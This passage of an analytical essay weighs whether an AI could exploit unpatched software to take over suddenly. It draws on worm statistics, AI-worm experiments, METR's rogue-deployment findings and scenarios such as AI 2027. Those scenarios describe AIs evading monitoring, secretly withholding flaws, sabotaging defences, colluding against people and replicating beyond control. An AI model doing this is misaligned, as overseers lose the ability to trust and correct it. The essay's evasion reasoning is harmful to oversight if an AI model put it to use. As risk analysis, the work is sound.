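With p at 1 in 1,000, the daily chance of discovery is 2% for 20 machines, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. A stealthier attacker who cut p to 1 in a million could hold 10,000 machines with only a 1% daily risk, but holding 10 million would expose the attack almost at once. The formula assumes that each machine's chance is independent, and one discovery may not reveal the whole campaign. Still, it helps explain how the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for so long while using so few of the networks open to them.

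### Power grids and other physical systems

An intruder on a power company's network doesn't automatically control the power. The office computers may be separate from those that run the equipment. Even after reaching the computers that run the equipment, the intruder has to know which commands do what in that particular plant, and get past safety devices and staff who can see that something is wrong.

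The Stuxnet worm, built to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how specific an attacker's knowledge of the target has to be. Its destructive part activated only when it detected the Siemens control systems used at the Natanz plant. It spread to other computers without damaging any machinery, so the number of infections was a very poor measure of its physical effect.

In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within a few hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand.

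Manual repair works less well as an attack grows. If ten crews each need three hours per substation, they can restore 100 substations in 30 hours, but 1,000 would take twelve and a half days. Physically broken equipment would take longer still.

Stopping a physical system is much easier than operating it. Slammer and the CrowdStrike update both disrupted air travel without affecting an aircraft's controls. An attacker could cause great harm this way but would still be far from able to run an airline or a grid for its own purposes.

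### What a patient AI operator would change

A patient AI operator could adapt its attack to each machine, spread slowly and wait before doing anything visible. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested part of this by building a worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also used public advisories to exploit three flaws published after the model's training ended.

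The test conditions favored the worm. Every machine had at least one known weakness, and none had antivirus software or a firewall, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

It was also slow. Going from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every 38 hours. The table shows how long several worms would take to grow a hundredfold if they kept their measured pace:

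| Worm | Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | About 1 minute |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 4 hours |
| WannaCry (2017) | 1.2 hours | 8 hours |
| AI worm in the test network (2026) | About 38 hours | 10 to 11 days |

The AI worm's figure is rough, because a network of 33 machines leaves little room to grow.

Varied software would protect owners less against an AI attacker. A conventional worm fails on machines its makers didn't plan for, but an AI can write a new attack for them. Seizing servers or cutting off an account with an AI company would also do less to stop it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, think small models may be only months from copying themselves across cheap household devices, with no central point to shut off. One small model ran on 8 of the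 9 types of hardware they tried.

Such devices make poor hosts for now. *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026) reports that, in the same research, 15 linked television boxes together ran a larger model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes to write. The worm would also have to move model files of several gigabytes between devices that seldom exchange data, and internet providers could notice the traffic. Better small models would reduce the speed problem faster than the risk of detection.

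Patience should help an attacker more with avoiding detection than with overcoming the other limits on an attack's size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that AI will help worms evade defenders and keep their access while defenders respond. But so far AI models have improved much less at evasion than at breaking in, and real campaigns remain small. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an AI-assisted espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, far fewer than the 18,000 that installed the SolarWinds update.

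Separating networks and backups would help only if an attacker couldn't get across the separation. The best models have already crossed internal barriers in a simulated company, and a patient intruder could corrupt any backup it can reach over the network. It couldn't alter a copy on a disconnected disk or stop staff from operating a switch by hand.

An attacker that waits also loses machines, because their owners keep updating and replacing them. If it loses 5% a month and gains no new ones, it has 54% left after a year. It can replace the losses by breaking into more machines, but each new intrusion is another chance for someone to notice.

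## The argument that an AI could use this slack to take over suddenly

No worm, botnet or compromised update has come close to a takeover. People who fear one usually have in mind an AI far more capable than today's models, or hundreds of millions of copies working together. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument to respond to, and no single text that unites people who worry about AI safety. The part of the argument about hacking is scattered across several works, and it matters less in most of them than one might expect.

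### What hacking does in each story

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because they could outnumber them. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

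10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs might turn on people and asks only what would happen if they did.

In Karnofsky's account, AIs working inside a company could exploit flaws in its servers to fake signs of ordinary work while pursuing their own plans. Later they could break into computers worldwide, until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Hacking matters even more if people deliberately keep the number of AIs small. A single AI could then break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find human helpers and start earning money to pay for more copies. Karnofsky's evidence that it would find the flaws it needed is thin. He offers a "general impression" that security holes are widespread,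 supported by a list of breaches, some quotations and a cartoon. The bug hunts of 2026 are much better evidence that such holes are widespread.

Researchers use the term "rogue replication" for an AI copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start an early form of this, called a "rogue deployment". In a rogue deployment, agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

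The companies could withdraw without explanation and could redact information, though METR says no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. The finding is also nine months old. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible" within months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a company called OpenBrain builds a series of ever stronger models. Early in 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Agent-2 never tries this, but Chinese spies steal it using an employee's login and a hardware weakness that reveals encryption keys. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious immediate damage because China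 has disconnected its most important AI computers from outside networks.

A later model, Agent-4, does work against OpenBrain, but it doesn't try to escape because the company keeps giving it more responsibility, including for cybersecurity. In the bleaker of the story's two endings, its successor becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. People let the AIs build a vast robot economy, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Even so, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the story's writers, expects hacking to be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics.

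Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) tell another such story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Within an hour, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic can no longer reliably monitor, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Sable then repeats certain thoughts while solving maths problems so that the next round of training will strengthen them.

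None of that requires a software flaw, but a later step may. In a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copies of Sable break into Galvanic. They replace a smaller model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, with weights Sable has chosen. Later in the story there is a global pandemic.

### The argument in five premises

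None of these works relies on hacking alone. An argument for sudden takeover by hacking needs five premises:

1. Much slack remains when such an AI exists.
2. The AI can find weaknesses that defenders' systems have missed.
3. It can use many of them at once, before anyone reacts.
4. Access to computers becomes lasting control.
5. People and other AI systems cannot recover.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all five hold is

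0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

If the three premises about finding and using weaknesses are each 95% likely, but the two about control and recovery are each only 30% likely, the chance that all five hold falls to about 8%. These percentages are invented, but they show why even overwhelming evidence of flaws can't establish that an AI could take over suddenly.

### Slack when such an AI arrives

There is plenty of slack today. In November 2026, maintainers had not yet fixed nearly 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and many old routers will never get another fix. The argument depends on how much of this slack will remain by the time an AI could use it to take over.

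Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks much less of this slack will remain. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted his critique of the AI 2027 scenario with comments. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. He argues that an AI that strong would face software that slightly weaker AIs had already been checking.

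Buterin expects security to favour defenders in the end, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. He also presents a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes top-quality security techniques. He accepts that some bugs will remain, mainly in programs that aren't critical to security and where it is hard to specify what people want the software to do.

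Kokotajlo's argument depends on how fast AI improves. He agrees that slower progress would give defenders more time, but in *AI 2027* only nine months separate the first superhuman programmer from an AI that is much better than people at every mental task. If owners halved the number of unpatched machines every 87 days, in line with Moody's median, about 11% would still lack a fix nine months after its release.

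Some exploitable weaknesses will therefore almost certainly remain over the next few years. There may be far fewer in the systems a takeover would depend on, such as military networks and AI companies' own servers, because the owners of those systems have the most reason to find and fix them.

### Weaknesses that defenders' systems missed

New models keep finding flaws that their predecessors missed. In the code-review test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 such flaws. An attacker with the strongest model could therefore expect to find a flaw even in code that defenders had searched thoroughly.

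In the story, 100 million superintelligent copies think 2,400 times as fast as people. Buterin replies that if they can't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence must be weaker than it is in the story. If they can, he argues, defenders should be able to use AI to remove the flaws.

The dilemma assumes that the AIs would help build defences. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that all the best AIs in the story belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to build it or build it badly. Agent-4 is in an even better position to undermine defences, since it runs the cybersecurity that is supposed to contain it.

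Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested that OpenBrain could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, get a separate list from human experts, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead to action, because employees would struggle to agree whether the AI was sabotaging them or had merely made a reasonable choice they disliked.

A similar check could work for flaws. Suppose an AI withholds one in every 20 flaws it finds. If researchers planted 100 flaws that it was able to find, the chance that it would report them all is

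0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

But an AI that could tell planted flaws from real ones might report every planted flaw and withhold the real ones it could use. By the time of Agent-3, the models in *AI 2027* can guess that some tempting situations are traps. This premise is therefore most plausible if the attacker has a better model than any defender, or if defenders rely on the attacker itself to check their code.

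### Many targets before anyone reacts

Cheap AI labour makes simultaneous attacks easier to imagine. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to take over the simulated Zero Energy network. At that rate, 10,000 copies could take over 10,000 similar networks in less than a day for about $1.7 million. This estimate favours the attacker, because nobody was defending the simulated network and real networks differ from one another.

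Secrecy is harder at that scale. Even if each of the 10,000 intrusions had a 99.99% chance of going unnoticed until the AI was ready to strike, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed is only 37%. Current models are far from 99.99% reliable at evading detection.

However, one discovery might not stop the attack. The owner of one network may not realise that thousands of others are affected, and an AI that notices the alarm could strike early with whatever access it has. It could also plan its response faster than people could, since Agent-4's copies think at about 50 times human speed and each could do about two days' thinking in the hour after an alarm. The computers and power stations under attack would still run at their normal speed.

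A sudden attack on many poorly monitored systems therefore looks feasible, but nobody has shown that an AI could secretly keep control of thousands of well-monitored systems at once.

### From access to control

Karnofsky describes how an AI might use temporary access to set up a more durable "headquarters", meaning property where it could run servers and build equipment without people shutting it down. Human allies could buy or rent the property in their own names, perhaps without knowing who they were working for. As the headquarters grew, the AI might gain enough destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

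An AI that seized infrastructure would also depend on it. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do much of the work that provides them. An AI that crippled the power grid might cut off power to its own computers. If it left the grid running, staff could still cut the power to its servers.

*AI 2027* accounts for this problem. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. The final attack comes about two and a half years later. By then the AIs no longer need human workers, because the robot economy was already producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

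Threats might let an AI gain control sooner. If it could credibly threaten to shut down hospitals and payment systems, it might persuade a government to leave its servers alone without running anything itself. But a threat would reveal the attack, and owners could then disconnect systems and replace equipment. The AI would have to keep control of the systems it had compromised while thousands of people and other AI systems tried to take them back.

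This is the weakest premise today because so much physical work still depends on people. It becomes stronger as companies and armies put more robots, vehicles and weapons under software control, and an AI that already operated a country's drones might not need to hack them.

### Recovery, and who would help

Victims of past attacks recovered with the help of working computers, outside experts and software makers who wanted to fix the problem. In Karnofsky's scenario, many of those helpers would be AI systems working with the attacker. He therefore doubts that a balance of power between companies or countries would protect people. He argues that if AIs everywhere are willing to coordinate against people, the outcome depends on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans.

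Buterin's alternative is a world with many independent defenders. He wants local authorities to run their own physical security, with open-source or locally developed technology, and individuals to have AIs loyal to them. These defences could deter an attack without guaranteeing victory, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk one that had a high chance of even partly failing.

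How well this works depends on how far ahead the strongest AI is. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate rises, the leader gets further ahead. Suppose two AIs follow the same path, six months apart. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the leader is about eight times as capable after two years.

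Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader, but only if at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems tolerable if the attacker needs years to build physical infrastructure. That reply is weaker for a sudden attack through existing computers, because such an attack wouldn't need new factories.

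AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two strong competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. Several AIs of similar ability don't guarantee safety, because all of them might be untrustworthy. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, expects such AIs to work together against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people instead and expose the others. People might offer it a better deal and could back their promises with courts and contracts. Thane Ruthenis doubted that people could enforce any deal with a superintelligence, because it could betray them once they were no longer useful.

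Defences might also arrive too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The lack of one such tool is weak evidence about network security, where companies are spending heavily on defence. But organisations often leave known flaws unfixed for months, which fits the concern that defences come too late.

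Kokotajlo also thinks computer security wouldn't be enough by itself. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to fight a war against the robots and drones that the AIs had built in the United States and China. He concedes that a real takeover might be much messier than the clean victory in *AI 2027*, but he still thinks people would be in a grim position.

### Gradual change with many similar AIs

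Karnofsky refers readers to Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* for a more gradual version of the danger, which doesn't require a single model to outwit the rest of the world in a week. In this version, people hand more and more work to many AI systems of comparable ability, and lose control as society comes to depend on them.

That makes sudden takeover by one hacker less likely, because other capable systems can notice an attack and repair the damage. It may also give people time to learn from smaller failures. But in Karnofsky's version, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, then act together when they see a real chance of success. He compares this to a revolution, which can have warning signs and still turn quickly into open fighting.

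Such a revolt could be sudden even if the preparation took years. But hacking would matter less, because the AIs would already have authorised access to companies, vehicles and weapons. To prevent it, people would need to know whether the AIs were trustworthy and whether they could coordinate in secret. Removing software flaws would help only against the parts of the plan that needed unauthorised access.

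### If older models have searched all public code

One way to test the five premises is to imagine a world with much less slack. In that world, developers have searched all publicly readable source code for weaknesses, using models one generation behind the attacker's, and users have installed every fix.

Suppose a widely used program began with 1,000 flaws. The older models found 800, and the attacker's model can find half of the remaining 200. That leaves the attacker 100 usable flaws instead of 900. But if a single flaw gives full control, one of the 100 may still work on every machine that runs the program. The older models' search helps defenders more if the attacker needs a chain of several flaws.

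The attacker could also get in through commercial software whose source code is private, which the search didn't cover, or through careless settings and stolen passwords, which it didn't fix. The AI running the search could also have deliberately left some flaws unreported. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 secretly cooperates with its successor, Agent-5, so a search by Agent-4 would offer little protection against Agent-5.

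Recovery should be easier in this world. Once the attacker uses a new flaw, defenders can study the attack, and an older model that couldn't find the flaw alone may be able to fix it after seeing how the attacker used it. Owners would still need computers they can trust and a way to distribute the fix.

All these benefits depend on users having installed the fixes.

### If there are no zero-days

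If every software flaw were public and had a fix, but people still used ordinary passwords and left many machines unpatched, an attacker that excels at finding new flaws would lose its main advantage. It could still look for forgotten machines, exposed passwords and accounts with too many permissions.

An AI could quickly build a large botnet from neglected routers and cameras. Well-run organisations would be harder to enter, because the attacker would usually need a login for each one. A supplier with access to many customers would be the most valuable target.

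Deceiving staff would work, but doing it on a large scale would attract attention. Suppose an AI sends a convincing message to all 1,000 employees of a company. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving away a password, the AI has a 63% chance of getting at least one. But if each has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting the message, the security team can expect about ten reports. The AI could reduce that risk by researching and targeting only a few people, but it would then have fewer chances to succeed.

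Owners could also recover more easily than after a zero-day attack, because the fixes already exist. They would still have to find every stolen login, rebuild damaged machines and make sure their backups were clean, which could take a large organisation weeks.

| Premise | Older models have searched all public code | No zero-days, but ordinary passwords and unrepaired machines |
|---|---|---|
| Much slack remains | Yes, mainly in private code, settings and passwords | Yes, mainly in neglected machines, settings and passwords |
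| The AI finds what defenders missed | Yes, including some flaws in public code | Only overlooked machines, logins and settings |
| It uses many at once | Yes, if it finds a flaw in widely shared code | Yes for neglected devices, but much harder for well-run organisations |
| Access becomes lasting control | As doubtful as today | More doubtful, because the easiest machines to seize are seldom important |
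| Nobody can recover | Less likely, if trustworthy AIs can help with repairs | Less likely, because fixes already exist |

In the world without zero-days, an AI could still do a lot of harm, but it would be much harder to explain how it could take over suddenly by hacking. The AI would have to find enough powerful logins and keep using them after the attack became obvious. More of the argument holds in the searched world, because one new flaw in shared software could still give the AI access to many important systems at once.

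### Routes that don't need a flaw

Low slack mainly stops an AI from suddenly seizing other people's computers, and does much less to stop an AI that people have chosen to trust.

The main route to takeover in *AI 2027* would still work if software had no flaws. Chinese spies might fail to steal Agent-2, since they rely partly on a technical weakness to extract the encryption keys. But the takeover depends mainly on decisions people make. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. Officials follow its successor's advice, and the army gives that successor a growing role because it promises weapons to match China's.

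The AI doesn't need superhuman powers of persuasion for this to work. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many of the people it advises already want to believe it is safe, and they fear losing to China if they stop.

An AI could also still accumulate resources slowly by earning money, recruiting people and renting servers as an ordinary customer. Secure software wouldn't prevent the rentals, but cloud companies could check who was paying, and investigators could trace the money. These checks may be easier to enforce than a ban on every crime that might fund the AI, though they would fail if a real person willingly rented the servers on its behalf.

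Causing severe damage requires much less than taking over. An attacker that finds enough weaknesses and uses them together can destroy data, as NotPetya did, or stop essential services, even if it loses access the next day. Buterin's point about deterrence also applies less well here. The risk of partial failure might restrain an AI with a powerful position to lose, but a criminal who only wants disruption could count partial failure as a success.

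Damage from cyberattacks could still make a later takeover easier. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity partly because the company fears Chinese hackers. A real wave of attacks could push governments and companies to do the same, authorizing an AI they can't fully check to access the systems they most want to protect.
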